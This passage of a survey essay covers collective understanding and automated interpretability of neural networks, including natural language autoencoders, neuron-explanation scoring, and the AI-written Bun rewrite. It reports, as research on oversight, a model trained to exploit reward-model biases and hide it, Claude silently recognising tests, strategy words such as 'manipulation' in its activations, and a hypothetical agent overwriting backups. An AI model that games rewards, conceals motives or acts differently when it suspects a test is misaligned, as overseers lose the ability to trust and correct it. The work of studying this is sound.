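John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors that measured the lifetime of certain particles. No one person had the time or the expertise to do the whole experiment, and some of the authors did not know how others had arrived at particular numbers. Hardwig concludes that either the group knows the result although no member does, or a person can know something without having the evidence, by relying on others who have it. Both options conflict with the idea that a rational person should always think for themselves.

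In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes how a US Navy crew works out its ship's position near land. Two sailors measure the directions of landmarks and report them by telephone. A third writes the bearings down, and a fourth draws them as lines on a chart, which cross at the ship's position. None of these sailors does the whole calculation alone, but their knowledge overlaps. Sailors usually take bearings before they move up to plotting, so the person at the chart can often tell when a bearing must be wrong.

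Philosophers disagree about whether a group can know what none of its members knows. Alexander Bird argues in *Social Knowing* (2010) that a scientific community still knows a published discovery that everyone has forgotten, because anyone who needs the result can find it in the journals. Jennifer Lackey objects in *Socially Extended Knowledge* (2014) that this separates knowledge from action, since a community cannot act on something that nobody in it is aware of. Her objection is serious for safety, because a warning about a neural network is of little use in an archive that nobody searches before the network is released.

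Understanding is harder to attribute to a group than knowledge is. If understanding requires a mind that grasps the explanation, as Strevens holds, then ten engineers who each grasp a tenth of a network do not understand it as a group. If understanding is an ability, the ten may have it, as long as they can work out together what the network would do in a new situation.

Shared understanding is harder to rely on when a question involves several parts at once. Suppose one engineer knows how a coding agent decides which files matter to its task, and another knows that it overwrites the others when it runs short of space. The agent may judge the company's backups irrelevant and overwrite them. Neither engineer would see this danger from their own part, so somebody has to combine the two facts. Shared understanding is therefore more useful for accountability, where it may be enough that someone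 competent can defend each part, than for finding dangers that nobody has specified.

### A theorem in 500 articles

Mathematicians have relied on shared understanding for one of their largest results, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as all the ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The classification places each of them in one of 18 infinite families or among 26 exceptions.

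The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up more than 10,000 pages in some 500 articles by about 100 authors. Daniel Gorenstein, who had set out a plan for the proof in 1972, declared it complete in the early 1980s. But the part on quasithin groups depended on a manuscript of about 800 pages that its author had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a new proof of about 1,200 pages. For two decades, mathematicians in other fields had used a theorem whose proof was incomplete, and most of them had no way to know this.

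The people who understood the proof were also growing old. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began writing a shorter, unified version, which Gorenstein did not live to finish. The first volume appeared in 1994 and the tenth in 2023, with more planned. Stephen Ornes described the work in *The Whole Universe Catalog* (2015) as a race to preserve the proof before the few people who understood it died. Naur would have recognised the problem that a young mathematician might find all the articles in libraries and still be unable to work out how they fit together.

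The classification is only partly a case of a group understanding something that no member understands as a whole, because Gorenstein had an overview of the proof, even if he had not checked every page. Mathematicians could divide the work because each article proved an exactly stated theorem, which others could use without following its proof. The gap arose where they relied on a statement before anyone had finished proving it.

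### Dividing up a network

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, come close to proposing this model for neural networks. They want researchers to study large networks as biologists study organisms, through what they call coordinated discovery. People with shared tools and concepts break a network's behaviour into smaller functions, look for the parts responsible, and keep refining a common account. But they want the result to be a holistic explanation of how the network works, and they do not suggest that an explanation nobody could grasp would be enough. Chris Olah, who led much of the early work in mechanistic interpretability, has compared the field to reverse engineering a compiled program. This comparison also leaves open how many people would have to share the result.

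Kästner and Crook's main example is research by Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers found a circuit that detects curves, with about 50,000 weights and neurons in five early layers. They generated images that strongly activated each neuron, grouped similar neurons into families and traced the connections back towards the input. To check that the neurons did not respond only to particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fillings. One of the researchers then followed their account to set the weights of a new circuit by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. The account takes only a few sentences. Early layers detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the last combine those into curves.

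This circuit is a good example of a part that people can understand separately, because one team could study curves while another studied something else. Many parts of networks are harder to separate, since single neurons often respond to several kinds of feature. Kästner and Crook think divisibility is a matter of degree, and that researchers can find out how far a network can be divided only by trying. They also describe CLIP, a network that matches images with text, which misclassified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label saying "phone" on it. Researchers traced the mistake to neurons that respond both to things and to the words for them. If one team had been responsible for how CLIP recognises objects and another for how it processes text, it would have been unclear which team should study these neurons.

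Trained networks also lack stable interfaces. The meaning of a pattern of activations can change as training changes the layers around it. A team's account of one part may therefore be wrong after the next round of training, even if the network performs the task as well as before. Kästner and Crook hope that findings will carry over from one network to another, because systems that do difficult tasks efficiently may converge on similar solutions. However, many of the networks that Wu and colleagues trained on the same task departed from the proposed mechanism. If researchers can turn an account into tests, they could rerun those tests automatically on every new version of the network, as software developers do.

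Networks also lack records that newcomers could use. A Linux developer submits each change with a message explaining the reason for it. Training leaves saved copies of the weights without explaining why they changed, so researchers have to write all the explanations themselves. Kästner and Crook acknowledge that this takes a great deal of skill, money and time, and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high.

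Psychologists have found that people often trust technology because they believe someone, somewhere, understands it deeply. If understanding of a network were spread over hundreds of specialists, people would need to trust how those specialists worked together, as well as the specialists themselves.

### A million lines in 11 days

Large software may become a worse example of shared human understanding. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner replaced the code of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, with a translation written by the AI model Claude. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the change. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, in a language called Zig. By 2026 it had grown to 535,496 lines, and its developers kept having to fix errors in how it handled memory. The new version is in Rust, a language that prevents many of these errors automatically. Sumner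 works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

The work took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. One copy translated a piece of code, at least two others checked the translation for mistakes, and another made corrections. Sumner supervised, changed the instructions when something went wrong, and read a lot of the code alongside the original. He cannot have read all of it, because the change added just over a million lines, more than one for every second of the 11 days. Before he accepted the new version, it passed Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks on some systems.

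Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig code also understands the Rust code, because he had Claude translate it closely and keep the structure. If so, the team has kept what Naur would call its theory. But the errors in the translation suggest that this is not quite true. Sumner reports 19 known regressions (things that used to work but broke), all since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated a list was inside a check that Rust leaves out of released versions, so those versions no longer updated the list. Someone who relied on their understanding of the Zig code would have misread that line.

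Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that the same tests had missed many errors in the old code, so passing them is weak evidence that the new code is sound. Kelley created Zig and has fallen out with Sumner, but the objection does not depend on his motives. Sumner can reply that he also relied on Claude's reviews, and that the new version fixes 128 errors. Liu (2026) raises a problem closer to Naur's. Liu argues that code nobody on the team has read in full is a black box to its maintainers, however thorough the tests, and expects them to struggle to find the cause of a serious failure. Sumner published his account less than two months after the change, so it does not settle whether this will happen.

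Bun still has developers who knew the old code, so it has not died in Naur's sense. The greater risk is that AI systems will also make later changes, and that newcomers will never learn the program's theory by making them. Bun's developers already have a program that searches for errors and sends them to Claude, which writes fixes for people to review.

There is little sign of this in Linux so far. LWN (2026) found that only 105 of more than 12,000 changes waiting for version 7.1 were tagged as tool-assisted, although developers may not always add the tag. It also concluded that the kernel would not run out of developers soon.

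## Having AI systems read networks and report to people

Researchers can give AI systems most of the work of interpreting a large network, instead of dividing the network among hundreds of specialists. This approach, called automated interpretability, uses AI systems to produce or test explanations of neural networks. The systems examine the activations and give people short reports in ordinary language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the mechanisms inside networks, lists automation as one of the field's six orientations.

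Unlike ARC's plan, this one keeps a human reader. But a safety reviewer who understands a report still needs some reason to think it matches the network. Researchers usually score the reports automatically, so how much the reviewer can trust a report depends on what the score measures.

### Describing one neuron at a time

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the neurons of its much smaller predecessor GPT-2. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* outlines the three steps:

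1. Explain: GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activation on each word, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. Simulate: GPT-4 receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each word.
3. Score: A program compares the predictions with the real activations. The score is their correlation, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

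Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "We met in March and again in May" are 0, 0, 1, 9, 0, 0, 1 and 8. Given the description "names of months", the simulator might predict 10 for March and May and 0 for everything else, which scores 0.99. Given "the word March", it would predict 0 for May and score 0.70.

Just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, received a description that scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI's announcement, the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. The scores may be low partly because no short description can cover a neuron with several unrelated meanings.

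The score measures how well a description predicts when a neuron is active, not how the neuron affects the rest of the network. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that responds to full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The description "full stops" would score equally well in both cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later found that even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

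Reading all of this method's descriptions at ten seconds each would take a person more than 850 hours. The reader would then know what many neurons respond to, but not how they work together.

Later researchers moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder features, which mix fewer meanings, and added simpler tests. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses two tests adapted from Paulo and colleagues. In detection, a language model reads a feature's label and a shuffled set of texts, and picks out the texts that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees a text with some words highlighted and judges from the label whether those are the words that activate the feature.

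### Translating activations into English and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method for translating as much as possible of what a language model's activations contain at one layer and one word into a few short paragraphs. The method uses two modified copies of the model. The verbaliser receives the activations where a word would normally go and writes a description. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the original activations from this description alone.

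Training needs no labels from people. In each round, a program measures the squared distance between the original activations h and the reconstruction ĥ, and adjusts the reconstructor's weights to reduce it. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the smaller the distance, so it becomes more likely to write descriptions that the reconstructor can use. The overall score is the fraction of variance explained:

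FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that always guessed this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The verbaliser produces nonsense if it starts as a plain copy of the model, because the model has never received activations in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. During reinforcement learning, they also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from the way it wrote after the warm start. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports an FVE of 0.712 in an outside test of Anthropic's public versions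 on new text.

The method requires a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every token it examines, so translating a whole transcript is impractical if it is longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### What the translations found in Claude

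Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. But the translations referred to Russian even before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with their responses left untranslated, and they found such examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is hard to imagine a question that would have led them to this observation with a method that only answers questions.

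Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned a suspicion. The figure was 26% for problems from a popular coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations.

Nobody can observe directly whether the model suspects a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that the measure of suspicion moved as expected. For example, it tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the same would happen if the model's state only registered artificial wording.

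AI also did most of the reading in this experiment. For each transcript, a program picked 50 tokens, the verbaliser described the activations at each, and a language model judged whether any description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

In another experiment, an AI agent audited a version of Claude that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scores its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Without the training data, the agent found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the translations, compared with less than 3% when it didn't.

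The translations gave people hypotheses, which they then had to test by other means. In one case, a rigged calculator returned 492, but Claude ignored it and gave the correct answer, 491. The translations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand, and the researchers confirmed this with an attribution graph, which traces how features influence an output. The translations describe only what the activations contain at one point. They might reveal that a model is about to answer 37, but unlike the clock account, they would not explain how it adds.

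### False descriptions that reconstruct well

The translations contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives Anthropic's accuracy figures for claims about the text Claude was reading: 64% for themes, 28% for named people or things and 24% for details. For example, a translation might correctly report that a passage is about Korean historical records but name a chronicle the passage never mentions.

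Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the method on three open models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Anthropic advises reading the translations for themes, and its researchers give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens. Claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check than claims about the text, which a reader can compare with the text itself.

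A description can allow good reconstruction and still mislead a human reader. If the verbaliser wrote "Norwegian" whenever the activations represented Russian, and the reconstructor learned to turn "Norwegian" back into the activations for Russian, the score would be as high as if both had used the right word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related to what the activations contain. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose.

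To look for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was probably not relying on exact wording or word order. But this test could miss the "Norwegian" code, because a paraphrase or a French translation would still refer to Norwegian. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the usual score with one from an independent reconstructor, which may not share such a code.

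Even without a code, part of a description may be enough to reconstruct the activations while the rest is false. Šekrst and Geld imagine describing a state as one that responds to words like "sorry" and in which the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough to identify the activations. If someone replaced the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, regardless of whether the claim was true.

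The experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this argument. It trained two verbalisers for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one with a normal warm start and the other starting from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false.

| Warm start | FVE after training | Claims about the text judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false descriptions | 0.68 | 0.7% |

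One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A verbaliser that started from only the last paragraph of each normal description, which concerns the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. Training removes text that is useless for reconstruction, but a false statement can survive if it helps the reconstructor. When every description in the warm start ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the verbaliser dropped that sentence within 100 rounds.

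Even the normal version's accuracy was low, perhaps partly because the model was small and the training data limited, since Anthropic's verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. But that verbaliser had a lower FVE, 0.61, so FVE is also a poor guide to accuracy across models. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that descriptions could be used to pick the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mostly as evidence that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

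The best evidence that the descriptions mean what they appear to mean comes from editing them. When Claude was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the description of its activations mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the references from rabbits to mice, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. About half the time, Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows only that the edited word picks out a state that affects the output, not that the state has the role the description gives it. This objection is weaker against a simple claim about the planned rhyme than against the claim that Claude believes it is being tested.

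### Agents that test their own descriptions

An interpretability agent is a language model that can run experiments on the network it describes and then revise its description, whereas a verbaliser writes a description without testing it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built InterpAgent, a system in which one agent looks for relevant features and another works out what each represents. They tested it mainly on sparse autoencoder features from Google's Gemma 2 models.

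To find features related to Spanish, for example, the system compares activations on Spanish texts with activations on other texts and keeps the features that differ most. The agent that explains them then works in a loop:

1. It proposes descriptions of a feature.
2. For each description, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not.
3. It runs the texts through the network and records the feature's activations.
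4. It ranks the descriptions by seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two sets of texts.
5. It looks at where the descriptions did worst and writes new ones.

If two different descriptions remain about equally good, the agent reports that the feature may have several meanings.

One feature's initial label was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After testing the feature, the agent found that it responded to informal French in discussions of technology. In another network, the system found two of the four neurons that researchers had identified by hand as important for closing quotation marks. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say this took less than two minutes, compared with about a day for a researcher.

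They report that refined labels were usually better than labels written in a single attempt. For each feature, the system ranked the original label against those from up to four rounds of refinement.

| Language model used by the agent | Features | Original label ranked first | A refined label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
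| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

This comparison favours the refined labels because there are four of them for each original. If the ranking were random, a refined label would come first 80% of the time. GPT-4o mini did worse, Gemini about the same and Claude only slightly better. With Claude, the original label came first for 10 features and the fourth-round label for 14, a difference too small to show much.

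The 80% benchmark is rough because the refined labels often resemble one another. A more informative test would compare the original label with the agent's final choice on texts that neither had influenced. Examples like the French feature show that refinement can help, but the overall gain is still uncertain.

The seven measures have much the same limitation as the correlation score for GPT-2's neurons. They test whether a label fits the texts that activate a feature, and some depend on a language model's output. The agent can also change a feature's activation and observe what the network does, but by default this does not affect the ranking. Averaging the seven measures can also hide a failure. One refined label for the French feature ranked above the original even though the texts that should have activated the feature, if the label were right, activated it less on average than the control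 texts did.

With GPT-4o mini, refining a label costs about 0.6 cents, so a million features would cost roughly $6,000. People could not read a million labels, but they could check the important ones, because the system keeps every description it tried, along with the test texts and results. A reader who doubts that a feature responds to informal French can look at the 24 test texts and their activations in a few minutes, without trusting the agent's summary.

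People also have to decide what to look for. The part of InterpAgent that finds features needs texts already sorted into groups, such as Spanish and non-Spanish text, or harmful and harmless requests, so it is less suited than Anthropic's translations to finding a danger that nobody has thought of.

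## Whether explanations of the largest models will exceed human grasp

Automated reports on a network are useful to a reviewer only if someone can understand what they describe. People who doubt that this will be possible for the largest models often run three claims together:

- A complete explanation of the model would be too long for anyone to read.
- The model uses concepts that people do not have.
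- Even a partial explanation good enough to be useful is out of reach.

A proof supports the claim about length. The claim about concepts rests so far mostly on an argument that such concepts could exist, and cases in which people already understand part of a network count against the claim about partial explanations. The claim about length is compatible with the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, because the principle does not cover what a network has memorised.

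### How short a complete explanation can be

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove an inequality that links an AI system's performance to the length of a complete explanation of it. Apart from a constant and a logarithmic term, it is

E[−log₂ Q(Y | X)] + E[length of e_X in bits] ≥ E[C(Y | X)].

- X is an input, Y is a correct output for it, and E is the average over the inputs and outputs in the system's environment.
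- Q(Y | X) is the probability that the system gives to Y. The log perplexity, −log₂ Q(Y | X), is 0 bits if the system is certain of Y, 1 bit if it gives Y a probability of one half, and about 10 bits if it gives Y one chance in a thousand. A low value means good performance.
- e_X is a completely faithful explanation of what the system does with X. From this text, a fixed program can compute the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone likes.
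- C(Y | X) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints Y when given X. A one-line program can print "01" a million times, so that string has a low complexity. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself.

Suppose an exam has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the examiner set the answer key by tossing a coin for each question. The input is the whole exam paper, and the output is the list of 1,000 answers, which has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. The table leaves out the fixed overhead, which would matter in an example this small.

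| AI system | Log perplexity | Minimum length of a complete explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every answer | 1,000 bits | Almost nothing |
| Knows the first 600 answers and guesses the rest | 400 bits | About 600 bits |
| Knows every answer | 0 bits | About 1,000 bits |

The two numbers cannot add up to much less than 1,000. Anyone with the explanation can compute the probability Q that the system assigns to each possible list of answers, and a standard coding method then gives that list a code of about −log₂ Q bits. A program can print the correct list from the explanation followed by that list's code, so together they can't be much shorter than the shortest program that prints it.

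If the correct answer were "yes" to every odd-numbered question and "no" to the rest, a system could score perfectly and have a short explanation. The theorem allows for such a system but does not imply that any particular network has a short explanation. Modular addition is a very simple task, but the clock account of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied leaves out small irregularities in the weights that affect its exact output probabilities.

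The theorem sets a much lower minimum length for an explanation of a single answer. A program can always print an answer by containing it, so the answer's complexity cannot be much greater than its length. If the system receives one exam question at a time, each answer adds only about one bit. The explanation has to be long only when it covers many unrelated answers.

Nobody knows how strong the bound is for real language models. Suzuki and Wang see little hope of computing the complexity of such an environment, and they only hypothesise that no short program can produce good text. High complexity alone would not make a long explanation necessary. If the examiner tossed new coins every time, the answers would be just as complex, but no system could predict them, and poor performance would satisfy the inequality even with a short explanation. The bound matters when a system can learn many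 irregular facts, such as the dates of battles or the spellings of surnames. Language models have learned many such facts, so the hypothesis is plausible. But a long list of dates is not hard to understand, and people use encyclopaedias without reading all of them.

### Who has to read it

The theorem is a problem for human readers but not for machines. Suzuki and Wang count a model's code and weights as a complete explanation of its behaviour. They estimate that a person reading English day and night, at 238 words a minute, would read about 4 billion bits a year. A small model with 7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, has 56 billion bits, which would take that person about 14 years to read. A computer can load the same file in seconds. ARC allows its explanations to be as large as the network, so the theorem doesn't obstruct its plan.

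The theorem does not apply to partial explanations either. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume every explanation is incomplete. They do not say how long a nearly faithful explanation must be. The clock account, which is close but not exact, is only a paragraph long.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

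Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more pessimistic about partial explanations in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while researchers want an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory, which holds less than a kilobyte. If such a billionfold compression were possible, the model itself could probably be far smaller. The modular addition network fits this argument well, because once people could explain it, they could have replaced it with one line of code.

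Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that compression loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and risks often arise. They cite past interpretability research as evidence. Researchers at DeepMind, for example, spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so the explanation was incomplete.

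One reply is that a model's size overstates how much there is to explain. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. Another reply is that nobody needs a single short explanation of the whole model. Sarkar agrees that explanations must leave out more as models grow, because too much information overwhelms the reader. But an employee can explain being late by saying that the bus was cancelled, without describing everything that happened in their brain.

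Hendrycks and Hiscott accept partial understanding. They want researchers to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study storms without tracing every molecule, and they say this approach has already helped make models more honest. Their argument is therefore mainly against explaining models from the smallest parts up.

The objection about edge cases is harder to answer. A person can study an unusual case once somebody has found it, but finding it may require more reading than people can do. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Reading one label per feature, at ten seconds each, would take about 94,000 hours, or 47 years of full-time work. A hundred people could finish in about six months, but they would still have about 578 trillion pairs of features that might interact left to examine.

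Something similar happened with ImageNet, a set of 14 million labelled pictures that researchers use to train image networks. Sarkar calculates that one person working eight hours a day would need more than 40 years to check every label. Some of the labels were slurs that any reader would have recognised, yet they stayed in the data for years until researchers went looking for them. So material can be easy to understand and still escape notice, though a targeted search may find it without anyone reading the rest.

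In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, and essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A large model is essentially opaque to everyone if every multiplication is relevant, but if only the elements that bear on a particular decision are relevant, whether the model is opaque depends on the decision. For example, a reviewer who wants to know why a model replied in Russian may need only one fact about its training data.

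### Concepts that people may not have

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may be unable to understand some parts of an explanation, which would make its length more of a problem. It defines a xeno-representation as a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which no adequate human concept exists. A mermaid would not count, because people can imagine one by combining a woman and a fish.

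Part of their case is that there are more possible properties than descriptions. If activations can take any real value, a layer has infinitely many possible states, and any set of those states defines a property. Every description, whether in English, mathematics or code, is a finite string of symbols, and all such strings can be put in a numbered list. Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list can include every set of states, so some properties have no description.

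The same argument applies to a thermometer. If temperature can take any real value, there are more sets of temperatures than descriptions, but that doesn't mean thermometers have alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most such sets are arbitrary and that only experiments can show whether trained models contain xeno-representations.

Real networks also store their activations with limited precision, so a layer has a finite number N of states and 2^N properties, any of which a long enough list could describe. Any distinction a network computes already has a description in the weights that compute it. A person may not be able to understand this description, but counting sets does not show how often that happens.

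Pierucci and colleagues argue more convincingly that researchers' search methods favor familiar concepts. Many methods start from a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and look for a matching pattern in the activations. Others find patterns without labels, but researchers often judge the results by whether people can name them. This helps explain why the literature is full of familiar concepts. It also weakens the evidence that models lack alien concepts, though it doesn't show that models have any. Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect a large overlap between human and model concepts, because models learn mostly from human writing.

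One proposed test is to look for a recurring pattern that has consistent effects when researchers alter it but that nobody can label satisfactorily. A hypothetical example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids the expected ending, and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. "A broken expectation" roughly describes all three, but the model might be using a more exact concept. However, a label can also fail for ordinary reasons. The feature may mix several familiar meanings, or the right label may not have occurred to anyone, as with the feature that InterpAgent eventually linked to informal French.

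Some kinds of training may make xeno-representations more likely. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which agents trained to cooperate developed codes that worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. In another experiment, agents that began with human language drifted away from it when rewarded only for completing the task. These experiments examined the agents' messages, not the concepts behind them, but they show that a code can be useful to machines without staying readable to people.

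If xeno-representations exist, researchers could still locate them, measure them and test their effects without being able to say what they mean. If one tends to precede harmful actions, a monitoring program could raise an alarm whenever it appears. Machine-readable explanation would then be useful even where human comprehension fails.

### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published a study of which internal states a language model is ready to talk about. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a method called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in an activation at one layer would alter the final layer, at the same word or any later one, and averages this over a thousand texts:

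J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t. Multiplying it by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, even if it never says them in this case. When Claude counted to five after being asked to count and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

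Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activations built from a small number of these token directions. Most of the model's features lie outside it. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still produce fluent text and make many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic reports that the model does not use the J-space for correct grammar or for recalling simple facts.

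A model's own account of itself would therefore leave out most of what it computes. But a state that the model cannot report may still be easy for people to understand. For example, models track a word's part of speech and the number of characters in a line, and both are familiar concepts to researchers. The lens also cannot show whether xeno-representations exist, because it only finds directions that correspond to single tokens.

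The finding is mildly encouraging for safety. In tests of Claude's behaviour, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the J-space when the model was considering its strategy, and "fake" and "fictional" appeared when it seemed to recognise a test. If dangerous plans depend on this kind of reasoning, they may pass through the part of the model that is easiest to put into words. However, Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete, so it could miss a plan.

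### Teaching people what a machine knows

People can also learn new concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach four of the world's top grandmasters chess ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for simple directions that correspond to plans spanning several moves. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if it was teachable, which they tested by checking whether it helped another AI system that did not already know it. They then made puzzles from positions that illustrated the remaining concepts well. In one position, most players would capture on the king's side with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side.

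The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's choices. Afterwards, all four were better at finding the moves AlphaZero would play. Their comments suggested that they understood its plans and had not just memorised moves. Schut and colleagues did not need to put the concepts into words, because the players could generalise from examples.

This is good evidence that people can learn some new concepts from a machine, but four players are too few to show how often it would work. The teachability filter may also have removed the hardest concepts before the grandmasters saw any. Many of the remaining concepts combined familiar chess ideas in unusual ways, which makes them more like the mermaid than like a xeno-representation. The players learned AlphaZero's strategy, not how its network computes a move. A less talented reviewer working on a subject without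 clear rules might learn much less.

Outside chess, people may need new words to understand AI, as John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. In their demonstrations, one new word controls the length of the model's answers and another makes the answers more varied. People already had both concepts, so the demonstrations show that a model can learn a word for a human concept. Giving people a word for a machine's concept is harder, because they also have to learn when it applies.

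Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose having the model teach through conversation, working out what a person already understands and adapting its explanations to that. This could make better use of a reader's limited time than a fixed report, but it requires a cooperative model. A reviewer looking for a hidden plan would be relying on the suspected model to choose what to explain, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is less suitable for high-stakes cases in which the model may be deceptive.

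## Whether people do better with explanations they can read

The practical case for human comprehension assumes that people who receive a readable explanation of a network will predict, debug or oversee it better than similar people who don't. Researchers can test this assumption, and it could be false even if the explanation is faithful and short. For example, a reviewer may understand every sentence of a report on a coding agent and still fail to predict what the agent will do.

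### Three ways to test an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three kinds of evaluation:

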